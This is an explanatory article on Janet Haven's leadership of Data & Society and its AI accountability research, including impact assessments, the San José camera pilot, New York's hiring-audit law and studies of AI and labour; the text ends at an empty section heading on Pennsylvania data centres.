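# Janet Haven and Data &amp; Society's research on AI accountability

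## Janet Haven's role and the case for studying AI in use

Janet Haven is the executive director of Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute in New York. Its staff study how artificial intelligence (AI) and other data-driven software affects people once companies and governments use it, for example to screen job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. Most of the researchers come from the social sciences rather than engineering, and much of their work is interviewing and observing the people around a system. In articles, interviews and government committees, Haven argues that AI policy should be based on this kind of research.

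### Haven's career and post

danah boyd, a Microsoft researcher who spells the name without capitals, founded the institute in 2013 and launched it publicly the next year. Haven came to it from philanthropy. As she told ACM (2023), a professional society for computing, in an interview that December, she graduated from college in the mid-1990s and moved to Central Europe to see the expected triumph of liberal democracy at first hand. She worked there in technology start-ups. By the early 2000s, living in Budapest, she had stopped thinking that triumph inevitable.

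In 2002 Haven joined the Information Program of the Open Society Foundations, a large funder of human rights and civil society groups, and she stayed in philanthropy for 14 years. The groups she supported at first used technology to open up controlled media or defend the rule of law. As the harms of data-driven systems became easier to see, Haven turned to the idea that technology itself needed governing.

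Haven joined the institute in February 2016 as its first director of programs, a role that included helping to shape its overall strategy, according to Data & Society's *Welcoming Janet Haven* (2016). Data & Society (2017) announced her appointment as executive director on 12 September 2017. boyd remained president until October 2022 and left the board in March 2023. By September 2026 she was a professor at Cornell, according to *The 'Jenga Politics' Threatening the US Census* (Hendrix, 2026). Haven was still executive director in July 2026, when the University of Washington's information school listed a talk she had given with Ben Lee (UW iSchool, 2026).

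The director of a nonprofit normally hires senior staff, divides the budget among programmes, raises money and speaks for the organisation. When Haven joined the National AI Advisory Committee, a federal advisory body, Data & Society (2022) described her job as leading the institute and defining "its position in the field". She shares authority with the board, which oversees strategic direction and finances and guides the leadership, as Data & Society (2022) explained when boyd stepped down as president. A separate director of research is responsible for the rigour and breadth of the studies. Alice Marwick, a communication scholar, took that post in September 2024 (Data & Society, 2024). Her predecessor was Jenna Burrell, formerly a professor at Berkeley.

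Haven's personal contribution is clearest in strategy and public argument. In her 2022 letter *Our Critical Moment*, she set out Data & Society's priorities for the next three years. The letter focused on governments, communities and social movements because each has its own power over how societies design and govern technology. According to ADM+S, an Australian research centre, the institute has also added programmes under her leadership, including one on technology and climate and the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, which tests ways of assessing algorithms.

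Other people led the research. Jacob Metcalf headed AI on the Ground, which worked on assessing algorithms, and Aiha Nguyen led Labor Futures, which covered technology and work. Sareeta Amrute ran Trustworthy Infrastructures, which studied how communities keep themselves safe online. Tamara Kneese joined in July 2023 as AIMLab's project director (Data & Society, 2023) and later led the climate programme. Meg Young has since led AIMLab. Findings from these teams are the work of their researchers, even when Haven presented them at a Senate forum or in a newspaper.

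The institute's stated purpose has changed during her tenure. On her appointment in 2017, Haven spoke of using empirical evidence to ground the cycles of hype around new technologies. Data & Society's *Organizational Strategy* for 2025 goes much further, setting the goal of shifting power away from the technology industry and toward communities and movements, though it describes the institute's position as "neither anti-tech nor anti-innovation". A political aim doesn't rule out careful fieldwork, but it is a reason to look closely at how researchers chose the cases for each study and whom they interviewed.

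### Money and independence

Data & Society received a founding gift from Microsoft and a final Microsoft grant in 2017, according to its *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023). boyd worked at Microsoft Research throughout, including the five years she presided over the board after the grants stopped.

Since January 2020 the institute has had a written policy on gifts. Staff consider a donor's values, the other groups the donor supports and the conditions attached to the money. They turn down donors whose reputation conflicts with the institute's values, or whose gift might appear to influence the work. They also refuse anonymous donations, though a donor known to the institute may ask not to be named publicly. The institute lists donors of more than $10,000 and publishes its tax filings and audited accounts. Data & Society's *Our Supporters* adds a general promise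 to take no funding that would expose the work to outside interference. No outside body enforces these commitments, but readers can check the published accounts.

Data & Society's *Annual Report* (2026) names 23 supporters, compared with 15 in its *Annual Report 2023*. Most are private foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Hewlett, Packard, the Omidyar Network, and Haven's former employer, the Open Society Foundations. The list does not include Microsoft or the companies best known for large AI models, but it does include a technology ethics lab that Notre Dame runs with IBM. The institute says it is funded entirely by charitable giving, although its supporters include the National Science Foundation, a federal agency.

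The list doesn't show how much each donor gave. The MacArthur Foundation records one award of $40,000 for 2023 and another for general operating support. Operating support matters more to a director, who can spend it on whatever the institute needs rather than on a project the funder has picked.

### The vocabulary

*Algorithmic accountability* means that those who build or use an automated system must explain its effects to someone who can impose consequences. Suppose a welfare office's software wrongly marks a family as fraudulent and stops its payments. The office is held to account if it must justify the decision to a judge who can restore the money, but not if it merely publishes an apology.

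*Sociotechnical research* studies a technology together with the people, institutions and work around it. For example, tests of a supermarket's scheduling software might show that it forecasts customer numbers very well, but they would not show that a cashier can't arrange childcare because shifts now change at two days' notice.

The word "sociotechnical" comes from research on coal mining. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a guide for policymakers, Chen and Metcalf describe a British mine owner who brought in machinery after the Second World War. It should have raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns cancelled the gains. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute, a new consultancy founded by a group of sociologists, observed and interviewed the miners.

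Under the old method, small, stable teams each worked their own tunnel and were paid by weight, which gave them quick feedback, pride and a rivalry with the next team. The new machines needed many men at once and pooled their output, so the teams dissolved. The researchers concluded that the owner could regain the lost efficiency only by treating the machinery and the miners' social life as a single system.

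An *algorithmic impact assessment* is a documented process for identifying what an automated system may do to people, ideally before anyone uses it. A school district considering software that assigns pupils to schools might first work out which children would face longer bus journeys, ask their parents, and write down what it will change as a result. When AIMLab opened, Metcalf spoke to the news site Semafor and compared the process to the environmental assessments that the law often requires of property developers before they build. Bills in Congress and the states would have required something similar for algorithms, but he thought nobody knew how to do it. He said technology companies would "get to grade their own homework" if the bills passed before anyone had tested a method.

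### The argument in the ACM interview

Haven's reasoning in the interview with ACM starts from the claim that nobody can predict a technology's effects from its technical properties alone. To succeed outside the laboratory, a system has to fit into human routines and infrastructure that are often invisible. The mine illustrates this, since the machine could do everything its makers promised. Chen and Metcalf still call technical analysis necessary, because only technical tests can establish whether the code works or runs reliably under controlled conditions. In a May policy brief, Data & Society (2024) likewise described technical assessments as insufficient on their own.

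Haven also argues that the rules for a technology rarely draw on the experience of the people who live with it. Often they are left out altogether, and policymakers treat imagined benefits to humanity as a whole as established fact. She thought technical and industry figures had too large a share of the federal discussions in 2023, though she accepted that their expertise was critical.

She concludes from these two premises that research grounded in people's experience should shape policy, and that the groups a system affects should help design and govern it. The premises support this reasonably well. If legislators cannot learn from a specification what a benefits algorithm will do to claimants, they need another source, and claimants are an obvious one.

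However, an impact assessment should come before people are exposed to a system, and the best evidence about a system in use arrives afterwards. Researchers can narrow this gap by studying similar systems and by asking the people a new one is likely to reach, but their findings at that stage are still forecasts. Good research also doesn't make its way into law unaided. In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and two colleagues (2025), three of whom worked at the institute, drew on two case studies to argue that "translating" findings for policymakers is not enough, and that much of the research's influence depends on lasting relationships with them.

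The last part of the argument borrows from Meredith Broussard, whose 2018 book *Artificial Unintelligence* criticises the belief that technology is always the solution to a social problem. Haven says society is fixated on "what can we automate?" when the more critical question is "what should we automate?" For example, a city that starts by asking what it can automate will compare vendors' fraud detectors. If it first asked what it should automate, it might find that most of the errors come from a confusing form, and rewrite the form.

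Sociotechnical research helps here because it examines whether a technology suits the problem at all and what non-technical remedies exist. Fieldwork can establish who benefits from a system and who is harmed by it, but whether that trade-off is acceptable is a value judgement. Haven described such trade-offs as "values-driven" in a 2022 letter. This is partly why she worries about a debate limited to regulation, since many of AI's effects on society will fall outside any regulator's reach. She wants a wider public conversation about where automation belongs.

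### Why Haven rejects self-regulation

If the people a system affects should help decide how it is used, its maker cannot be the only judge of whether it is acceptable. Haven already held this view in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, when she warned in a letter against letting the future depend on what powerful platforms were willing to do.

She and Burrell applied it to AI laboratories the following spring. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. Haven and Burrell replied on 3 April in *AI Harms Are Already Here*, which called the letter "a clever bit of rhetoric". They acknowledged that some signatories were sincerely worried, but argued that a handful of private actors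 could already set the direction of AI for everyone. A pause in which the industry assessed its own risks, they argued, would leave those same actors to decide what counted as safe enough.

They wanted regulation that protects people's rights against harms already occurring. They proposed starting with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five principles that the White House science office had issued in October 2022, provided that government enacted them with real enforcement power.

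The reply was a little harsh on the letter, which also called for new regulatory authorities and for a government moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Six months later, the letter's organisers pressed for regulation again in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Both camps wanted the state involved, but they differed over whether the harms of present systems or those of more powerful future ones should come first, and over who should write the standards. Haven and Burrell's objection is fair on the second point, because the letter gave that task to the laboratories together with independent experts.

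In the ACM interview, Haven called voluntary good practice by companies "absolutely critical" but insufficient, because without enforcement a company has strong incentives to push the risks of its product onto other people. For instance, a lender whose software wrongly refuses mortgages saves on staff, while the refused applicants suffer from its mistakes. Government can define the harms that society will not allow and make it expensive for companies to cause them. It already does so for food, transport, energy and housing, and Haven saw no reason to exempt software.

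The interviewer raised two standard objections, that law cannot keep pace with the technology and that national rules are of little use against a global industry. Haven answered that lawmakers could already draw on the Blueprint, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, a large body of scholarship, and the example of the European Union's AI Act. This only partly answers the objection about pace, because the two American documents were voluntary guidance. They could save Congress drafting time but could not provide the enforcement her argument depends on.

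By 2025 the dispute in Washington had moved from adding rules to suspending them. That September Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act. *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025) reported that the bill would let AI developers apply for waivers or modifications of federal regulations while they tested products or offered them temporarily, through a programme that the White House science office would set up. In *The Hill*, Haven and her colleague Brian J. Chen attacked the bill as "dangerous self-regulation" and, in Data & Society's summary of their article, a liability shield for the industry. "Self-regulation" is not quite accurate, since a company would still have to apply to a government programme for its waiver. Their complaint about liability does not depend on that term, because a firm excused from a rule has less to fear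 from breaking it, and the risk moves back to the people who use the product.

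## How algorithmic impact assessments are designed and tested

In 2021, Emanuel Moss, Jacob Metcalf and three colleagues published *Assembling Accountability*, a Data & Society paper on how to assess algorithms. It compares five kinds of impact assessment that governments and companies already used. City planners use fiscal assessments to estimate how a new development will affect the city's budget. Environmental assessments cover effects such as pollution and lost habitat, and human rights assessments cover the effects of a company's operations. The other two deal with personal data. US federal agencies carry out privacy assessments, and European law requires data protection assessments.

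The researchers read legislation, regulatory documents, histories and sample reports, and found the same ten components in all five. The table illustrates them with a 2014 case in which Anadarko Petroleum wanted to build dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming.

| Component | What it settles | The Wyoming gas wells | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | Why anyone must take the assessment seriously | Federal environmental law | The law is so vague that companies regulate themselves |
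| Actors and forum | Who must answer for the project, and to whom | Anadarko answers to the Bureau of Land Management | The actor judges itself, or the forum has no power |
| Catalysing event | What sets off an assessment | The wells would stand on federal land | Exemptions let developers avoid the trigger |
| Time frame | When assessors do the work, and whether they repeat it | Before the bureau decides on a permit | Assessors start before the design exists, or too late to change it |
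| Public access | Who may read the results | The bureau publishes the impact statement | Officials keep it secret, or only experts can follow it |
| Public consultation | Who may contribute, and how | Anyone may comment during a set period | Officials collect comments and ignore them |
| Method | How assessors gather and compare evidence | Fieldwork on air, soil, water, species and artefacts, with a smaller project and no project as comparisons | Developers fill in a checklist without looking at the world outside |
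| Assessors | Who does the work | Consultants whom Anadarko hired | They soften their findings to stay popular with industry |
| Impacts | Which effects count, and how to measure them | Effects on environmental resources, graded by severity | A common measure leaves some harms out |
| Harms and redress | What people may suffer, and what remedy they have | Steps to reduce damage, and the courts if the assessment is inadequate | People with an unforeseen harm have nobody to tell |

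A weakness in one component may be tolerable if another makes up for it. Anadarko hired its own assessors, which looks bad, but a federal bureau checked their work and could refuse the permit. Facebook also hired outside consultants in 2018, for a human rights assessment of its role in Myanmar, but no outside body could demand changes, so the company decided which findings to act on. Moss and colleagues make the same objection to voluntary audits, however much a company may learn from them.

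### Impacts and harms

An assessment measures impacts, which are different from the harms people suffer. In an example from Moss and colleagues about hiring software, the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is that somebody unfairly loses a job.

In a companion paper, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), the same five researchers argued that people construct impacts by choosing which real effects to count and how to measure them. These choices depend partly on who is responsible to whom. River sediment, for instance, counts as an environmental impact because a developer needs a permit and an agency can object to the sediment. Accountability also depends on these choices, because without an agreed measure the agency has no standard to hold the developer to. The researchers concluded that affected communities should help decide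 what counts as an impact.

A standard measure can stop reflecting the harm it is meant to assess. In 2016 Menlo Park, California, commissioned a fiscal assessment of a proposed development. It converted effects on schools, street safety and jobs into effects on the city's budget, which let councillors compare them, but a city can have a budget surplus and still have crowded classrooms. The Myanmar assessment is a worse case. The consultants interviewed about 60 people in the country. Their report described effects on abstract rights such as privacy and security but never used the word "refugee", although more than half a million Rohingya refugees had fled Myanmar.

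Algorithms are also difficult to assess because they can do harm either by failing or by working exactly as intended, which Moss and colleagues call the specification dilemma. Facial recognition that confuses two men can put the wrong one in jail, but an accurate system can still frighten people away from a protest. A test of accuracy across groups, like the bias audits that New York City requires for some hiring software, can detect mistaken matches but not whether people are avoiding protests.

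These cases show that a measure can miss a harm, but not how often this happens. The researchers chose the five practices partly because they resembled the problems that algorithms raise, and they did not test whether any arrangement of the components reduced harm. They also declined to recommend an arrangement, arguing that the people involved should choose one together. That is consistent with their argument, but it gives little guidance to a city official who must assess a system next month.

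The existing models for impact assessments were not much help either. Canada's Treasury Board required federal agencies to complete an electronic questionnaire, which produced a risk score from their own answers. The defence department decided it could skip the questionnaire for hiring software because the software did not make the final decision. In the United States, a 2019 bill would have required companies to assess their systems but let them choose whether to publish the results.

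### AIMLab's method

AIMLab designed a process that an ordinary city department could run. After 18 months of trials, it included the process in the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit*, which Data & Society released in May 2026 with the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies in which San José, California, plays a leading part. The toolkit is for city staff and for product teams elsewhere who have no large technical team but can talk to the people a system is likely to affect.

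Staff first draw up an outreach plan, listing the groups the system may affect and the local organisations that work with them. Data & Society's earlier guide, *Start Here*, told staff to evaluate AI with vulnerable and marginalised people in mind, because new systems are more likely to harm them. The 2026 toolkit refers more neutrally to the people a system is most likely to affect. Cities may find that wording easier to adopt, but it gives staff more latitude in choosing whom to invite. Street cameras, for example, affect both a cycling club and a family living in a van, and staff could choose the club because it is much easier to invite.

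Each organisation then takes part in two sessions. The first is a 90-minute introduction to AI, so that people with no technical background can join the later discussion. As an alternative, Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* offers a 45-minute workshop on using ChatGPT. The second session is a presentation on the system, lasting at least ten minutes, followed by an hour's discussion.

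Data & Society's *Session 2 Run of Show* includes a sample timetable for that discussion. City staff take five to seven minutes to explain the problem, the technology and where they would use it. A facilitator collects first reactions for ten minutes, then spends 15 minutes each on hopes, concerns and expectations, including who should see the data and how long the city should keep it. Ideally the organisers record everything. They analyse the main questions, worries and personal experiences, and the groups can correct the analysis in a final session. The organisers then write a report, which Data & Society recommends posting publicly.

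This approach costs more than a questionnaire. The list of resources includes an accessible room with a screen, trained interpreters, snacks, childcare, gift cards for participants and a fee for each community organisation. The payments address one of the failures that Moss and colleagues identified in 2021, which is that consultation can exploit people by taking their time without paying them.

The method does not measure the size of a system's effects. Benefit claimants may warn that a fraud detector will wrongly stop people's payments, but their warning can't show whether this will happen to five families or five thousand. Data & Society presents the sessions as a complement to tests of performance and cost, and wants the concerns people raise to become priorities for measurement. That role seems right, because attendance depends on whom staff invite and who is free that evening, so the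 number of people who voice a worry is a poor guide to how common the problem will be.

### The San José pilot

AIMLab developed much of this in San José. In July 2023 the city council told staff to find out whether object detection software, which finds and labels things in images, could automate enforcement of a 72-hour parking limit. From December 2023 to July 2024 the city collected footage from vehicle-mounted cameras, mainly in District 10, and four vendors tested their software.

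The software scanned for potholes, dumped rubbish, blocked bike lanes, tents and vehicles people might be living in. The City of San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* included parking violations and abandoned vehicles in its list of authorised uses, but did not mention tents. The protocol prohibited using the data to identify individuals, investigate immigration status or actively monitor people for law enforcement, though police could still request stored footage.

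The city's digital privacy office expected objections and was already consulting community organisations with AIMLab during the pilot. According to *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025), AIMLab heard mainly from residents who worked on immigrant rights, while the city approached groups representing homeless people. Many residents feared that the city would use the system to penalise people in vans and tents rather than help them find housing. They also raised two problems that cameras would not fix, high rents and long waits for shelter.

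The assessment was still going on in 2024 when the journalist Todd Feathers reported on the pilot on the front page of the *Guardian*, describing it as the country's first use of automated surveillance of homelessness. The public reacted fiercely, and city staff said they would reassess the project. The city then shifted the project's focus from encampments and lived-in vehicles to road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment. By August, *San José applies AI to improve street safety* (Andrews, 2024) described the project in terms of blocked bike lanes and dumped objects.

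Young and Kneese give the newspaper most of the credit for the change. Their account is more believable because both worked on AIMLab and had good reason to credit the assessment instead. However, the software's poor accuracy may also have contributed, and might have been enough without public pressure. It recognised lived-in vehicles with only 12.5% accuracy, compared with 97% for potholes, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The department also reports that the city dropped encampment detection for lack of capacity as well as for privacy reasons.

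The city may not have given up on detecting lived-in vehicles. A September 2025 press release from the City of San José, *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy*, still listed them among the software's targets. This may be old wording, but Young and Kneese published their account of the change a month later and do not mention it.

The city kept consulting residents in the second phase but started with a different group. It held two webinars aimed at cycling clubs and similar groups in February 2025 and ran an information table at a street festival in June, according to Lizzette Arias of US Ignite, a nonprofit supporting the project. In early survey results, residents were comfortable with the technology as long as humans oversaw it, but a diagram caption in the same article describes a future system that needs no human to verify what the AI "sees". Arias says residents' feedback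 led to a greater emphasis on bike lanes and to privacy controls such as blurring faces. By April 2024, however, the city had already promised in its protocol to blur faces.

Ala'a Kolkaila, a fellow placed in the city government, writes in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Fellowship Field Notes* that a citywide plan to ask residents what the cameras should detect is in development.

### Who could make the city act?

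The San José assessment can be checked against the ten components from 2021, although the judgements here are not Data & Society's. The public consultation was fairly good, because residents could discuss the system's purpose as well as its details. The assessors came from outside the city government but depended on it for access. Their method suited the question, because discussion brought out the fear of punishment while city staff separately checked the vendors' accuracy. The assessment took place after the cameras had started collecting footage but before the city had decided on wider use.

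The other components were weaker. The catalysing event was a privacy office's foresight, and the legitimacy rested largely on the city's own promise to consult residents before and after the pilot. A less careful department might have skipped the assessment. Public access was poor when it mattered most, and city staff later told AIMLab that publishing earlier could have addressed some of the concerns in the *Guardian*.

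The city's measure of impact also had little to do with the punishment that residents feared. The city counted how often the software recognised a lived-in vehicle, so a more accurate detector would have scored better while making it easier to tow people's homes away. The protocol provided a comment form and an email address for concerns, but no redress for anyone who lost a vehicle.

The city was largely both the actor and the forum, since its departments ran the pilot and the protocol left oversight to the city. The council had ordered the evaluation, so it could presumably have ordered staff to stop, and voters could have replaced the council. A court could have intervened only if the city had broken the law. AIMLab, the residents and the *Guardian* could not require the city to do anything. The *Guardian* could embarrass the city, though, and Moss and colleagues accept that public censure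 can serve as a loose kind of forum. Such a forum is unreliable because it depends on a reporter taking an interest.

### What the pilots can establish

The lab's next two pilots involved chatbots. From November 2023 to February 2024, it worked with the Mozilla Foundation and a South African nonprofit on Zuzi, a service built on GPT-4 for survivors of gender-based violence. Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Kwanele and Mozilla* (2025) describes two rounds of workshops with community participants and frontline workers. For *Pilot 3 Wellness Company and Zenith Chatbot* (2025), students at a private university in San Francisco tried a commercial chatbot that offered tarot readings. Participants warned that survivors could be retraumatised and that users could become dependent on a wellness chatbot.

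In its summary of all three pilots, Data & Society concludes that participants found risks that technical audits alone would miss. The participants did find serious risks without any expertise in AI, but establishing whether an audit would have missed them would require auditing the same systems and comparing the two lists. A competent tester of a chatbot for abuse survivors, for example, might well think of retraumatisation.

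Showing that assessments reduce harm would be harder still. In San José, the assessment, the newspaper story and the software's trial overlapped, so nobody can say what the city would have done with only one of them. A better test would compare similar projects in cities with and without an assessment, for example by counting how many lived-in vehicles each city towed over the next year. Data & Society says in *Our Impact* that it "reached millions" through AIMLab, but that measures its audience rather than any reduction in harm.

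### The lab's doubts about its own work

AIMLab's staff reported in Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024) that almost all the pilots had taken far longer than expected. One product changed dramatically 20 minutes before the first workshop. Some of the partners' employees lost their jobs during the work, and others rushed because their contracts were about to end.

They also worried that by taking part they might "inadvertently" approve a harmful system, especially since they often had no final say over what happened to it. They say they do not certify any system as safe, and they use a written template to decide whether a partnership is too risky. Some partners told them that having outsiders present made it possible to slow down or refuse a project. This is somewhat reassuring, but a company can still advertise that it worked with community researchers, even if they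 did not certify its system.

After San José, Young and Kneese propose that assessors report directly to senior officials, hold some sessions in public and post early findings, while keeping separate meetings for the people most at risk. They also propose working with journalists and advocacy groups, though they admit that developers are less likely to give access to people who brief reporters. They would also treat a slower timetable as an end in itself, because it gives staff time to reflect. This proposal is less convincing, because delay also postpones a project's benefits, such as quicker pothole repairs, and an assessment can hardly fail if delay counts as success.

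Involving the public earlier looks more promising. The toolkit recommends starting ideally while staff are still defining the problem, though it also covers starting during a pilot or deployment. *Gear Shift*, a 2025 Data & Society publication, argues for public input before a government buys technology, when residents can still propose something other than software and officials have no purchase to defend. In San José, the council had already named the technology when AIMLab's discussions began.

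Publishing assessments would also help, because residents could then object when a city ignores one. But the toolkit only recommends publication, so an agency can withhold an unwelcome report. Data & Society accepts that findings influence decisions when news coverage or a legal mandate backs them, and otherwise risk becoming symbolic. Haven has called for governments to make assessments mandatory.

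## Studies of workers, communities and a hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires a yearly *bias audit* of some hiring software, which tests whether its results differ between groups such as men and women. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers from Data & Society, Cornell University and Consumer Reports, it was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial systems. The law gives some idea of what happens when a legal duty is weakly enforced.

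### What the law requires

An employer that uses the relevant software must hire an independent auditor every year and post the results on its website. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's rate divided by the men's rate is 0.6. US regulators generally take a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a convention called the four-fifths rule. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial groups and for combinations such as Black women.

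Local Law 144 lets an employer keep using software that scores 0.6, as long as it publishes the figure. Publication was supposed to lead applicants to avoid employers with poor results, which would make employers want fairer software. Employers must also tell applicants that software will assess them. But they do not have to offer a human review unless another law requires one, for instance because of a disability, so an applicant who objects may have to apply elsewhere.

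The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can impose penalties of $500 to $1,500 a day. It relies on complaints because the law gives it no power to look for violations. Applicants can't sue under the law.

The audits are also narrow, covering race and sex but not age or disability. An audit under Local Law 144 would not have measured the bias at issue in the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, reached in 2023 in a case about software that automatically rejected older applicants.

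### Why a missing report proves little

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 5%, and notices to applicants from 13, or 3%.

The study can't show that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law. The law applies only if the software's score is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides other conclusions, including a human's. Employers judge for themselves whether this is the case. A bank that gives the score more weight than the interview needs an audit, but a bank that rents the same program and weighs the two equally doesn't. An applicant can't tell from the two websites which bank is which.

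Other explanations are more innocent. An employer may not use such software, may not have heard of the law, or may still be waiting for an auditor. It may have emailed its notices to applicants, or put its report somewhere the students didn't look. Less innocently, it may have completed an audit and decided to keep it private. The researchers call this uncertainty *null compliance*. It prevents outsiders from counting violators, although they can count the employers that have visibly complied.

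Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits, since a ratio of 0.6 could help federal regulators or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case. The researchers put the theoretical maximum penalty under the city's law at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which may mean that the software was fair or that employers with worse results did not publish them. Nobody can tell which from 18 employers' reports, and the researchers could not establish whether the law had reduced discrimination.

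### The auditors and the enforcers

A companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), looked at the same law from the auditors' perspective. Data & Society worked on it with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The researchers sent 42 invitations and interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. Some auditors who had published reports declined to take part, and the big management consultancies were not yet doing this work, so the study is better at identifying problems than at showing how common they were.

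The auditors had great trouble getting data. The law puts its duties on employers, but many employers rent their software from a vendor, which holds the technical details and training data. The city had little choice but to regulate employers because most vendors are outside its jurisdiction. Auditors also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The researchers identified four auditor roles offering different services, although the law required only a report.

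The researchers blame industry lobbying for narrowing the definition of covered software so much that most companies thought they were exempt. The definition also leaves out simple scoring systems whose weights a person sets by hand, even with the intent to discriminate. Some of the researchers had commented on the city's draft rules as part of a group of 13 civil society organisations among 46 commenters. They were therefore hardly neutral about the result, but anyone can check their reading of the definition against the rules. Their four recommendations to policymakers call for clearer definitions and metrics and more accountability.

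In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, provided a more independent check. The comptroller's staff found that the city department had received only two complaints about hiring software, and that three quarters of their test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. These were only potential violations partly because it was still unclear who the law covered.

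The forum is the weakest of the ten components of an impact assessment under the hiring law. Applicants are supposed to judge employers but often can't see the evidence, and the department waits for complaints from people who can't know that anything is wrong. A public register would help, particularly if employers also had to list exempt software and explain the exemption, because an exemption could then no longer account for a missing entry.

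### Labor Futures and algorithmic management

Labor Futures, the programme that Aiha Nguyen leads, focuses more on people who already have jobs. Data & Society's *Labor Futures* lists worker surveillance and gig platforms among the programme's past subjects. Both involve *algorithmic management*, the use of software to hire, schedule, monitor, rate or discipline workers. For example, a delivery app may assign a driver's routes, time the stops and suspend the driver's account after bad ratings. In Siegel Family Endowment's *Alexandra Mateescu on Workers' Experience of Technology*, Mateescu, a founding member of the programme, treats AI as an extension of these older tools of surveillance and control.

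Nguyen's team is also wary of assuming that AI will cause mass unemployment, which they think distracts from changes in pay, working conditions and power among people who keep their jobs. Their two main publications of 2026 are a study of training in one city and an argument about the whole economy.

### Learning AI in Atlanta

In *(404) Job Not Found* (2026), Anuli Akanegbu, a cultural anthropologist who lives in Atlanta, studied what employers and training programmes there mean by "AI literacy" and how their ideas about skill affect Black workers. She spent months observing training programmes, professional workshops and technology conferences, and interviewed people in technical jobs, such as engineering, and in related ones, such as marketing and customer support. She met a few participants socially, through small talk about her work.

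Atlanta is a good place to study whether skills alone bring security, because about a quarter of its technology workers are Black, compared with less than 7% in San Francisco and San Jose. Yet white households in Atlanta hold 46 times as much wealth as Black households.

The workers she met were under pressure to become AI literate, but nobody had defined the term for them. One engineering manager said that new hires who showed no interest in AI would probably be replaced. Several workers did not know whether AI literacy meant coding, using a chatbot, managing data, or putting the right keywords on a résumé. Federal policy made AI literacy a priority without defining it, and Microsoft's online skills assessment largely equated expertise with skill in using Microsoft's own products.

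Akanegbu calls this "strategic abstraction", meaning that vagueness lets governments and employers make large promises while leaving workers to figure out what to learn. She shows convincingly that the definitions are vague and that this burdens workers. It is harder to say whether anyone intends the vagueness, because a quickly changing technology would produce confused definitions even if everyone involved were trying to be clear.

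She also compares two Black workers in very different positions and concludes that opportunity often depended more on their networks and social position than on their skill. Two cases can illustrate how this happens, for example when a referral gets someone past a filter that stops an equally able stranger. But we can't tell from them how much of the gap between Black and white workers is due to networks and social position, especially since the study concentrated on Black workers.

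In a policy brief based on the research, Oduro and Akanegbu (2026) write that some people take courses to enter a field but find short-term, badly paid work. Others cannot attend because of everything else they have to do to get by. Data & Society (2026) therefore wants governments to remove barriers to training as well as pay for courses. This would help the second group more than the first, since childcare, for example, lets a parent attend a course but does not create a good job afterward.

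### The argument of *Last Place in the AI-First Economy*

Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto (2026) argue more broadly in *Last Place in the AI-First Economy* that the AI industry's plans depend on weakening workers, and that this results from business and political decisions rather than technical progress. They drew on research, press reports and 15 interviews with 21 experts in mid-2025, then discussed their framework with a working group that October. The experts included labour and civil society leaders and researchers with links to workers. Employers and software vendors might have given a different account.

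One of the argument's four components is *weaponized efficiency*, the use of efficiency claims to justify changes that may not make anything more efficient. For example, health insurers have used generative AI to deny claims faster, and hospitals have used it to write appeals against the denials. Both can report higher output while the patient is no closer to having the treatment paid for.

*Institutional capture* happens when underfunded public services come to depend on AI companies. Recent federal legislation requires many people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, to prove regularly that they work. State agencies must process millions of these checks, and some are turning to AI to cope. Mateescu and colleagues worry that agencies will find it hard to leave a supplier once they have built their services around its product.

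*Occupational erosion* is a trade's loss of standing and of control over its own standards, even where the jobs remain. The *Washington Post* said it would use more nonprofessional writers, with an AI editor to coach them, and laid off many professional staff a few months later. The timing suggests the two may be linked, though newspapers were cutting staff long before they had AI editors.

The last component, *racial and structural inequality*, concerns who is harmed. Film and television studios have used generative AI for work that writers' assistants and other junior staff used to do. People from groups the industry has historically excluded are more likely to hold those jobs, so they lose both a wage and the usual path to senior jobs.

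These examples show that each of the four processes can happen, but not that they reinforce one another across the economy, as Mateescu and colleagues propose. Their doubts about productivity rely partly on mixed results from earlier coding assistants, and coding agents have since become far more capable. Their point about power holds up better, because the question of who benefits remains even when a tool saves time.

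The most encouraging case they report is at the news outlet *Politico*, where journalists had a union contract with terms on AI. An arbitrator ruled that management had broken those terms by using editorial tools that fell below journalistic standards. Arbitration worked as a forum here because the journalists could see the tools, they had a written standard to compare them with, and somebody outside the company could rule on the dispute. A job applicant in New York has almost none of these advantages. Unfortunately, as Mateescu and colleagues point out, unions tend to be absent from the occupations most exposed to generative AI.

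### Pennsylvania and the data centres

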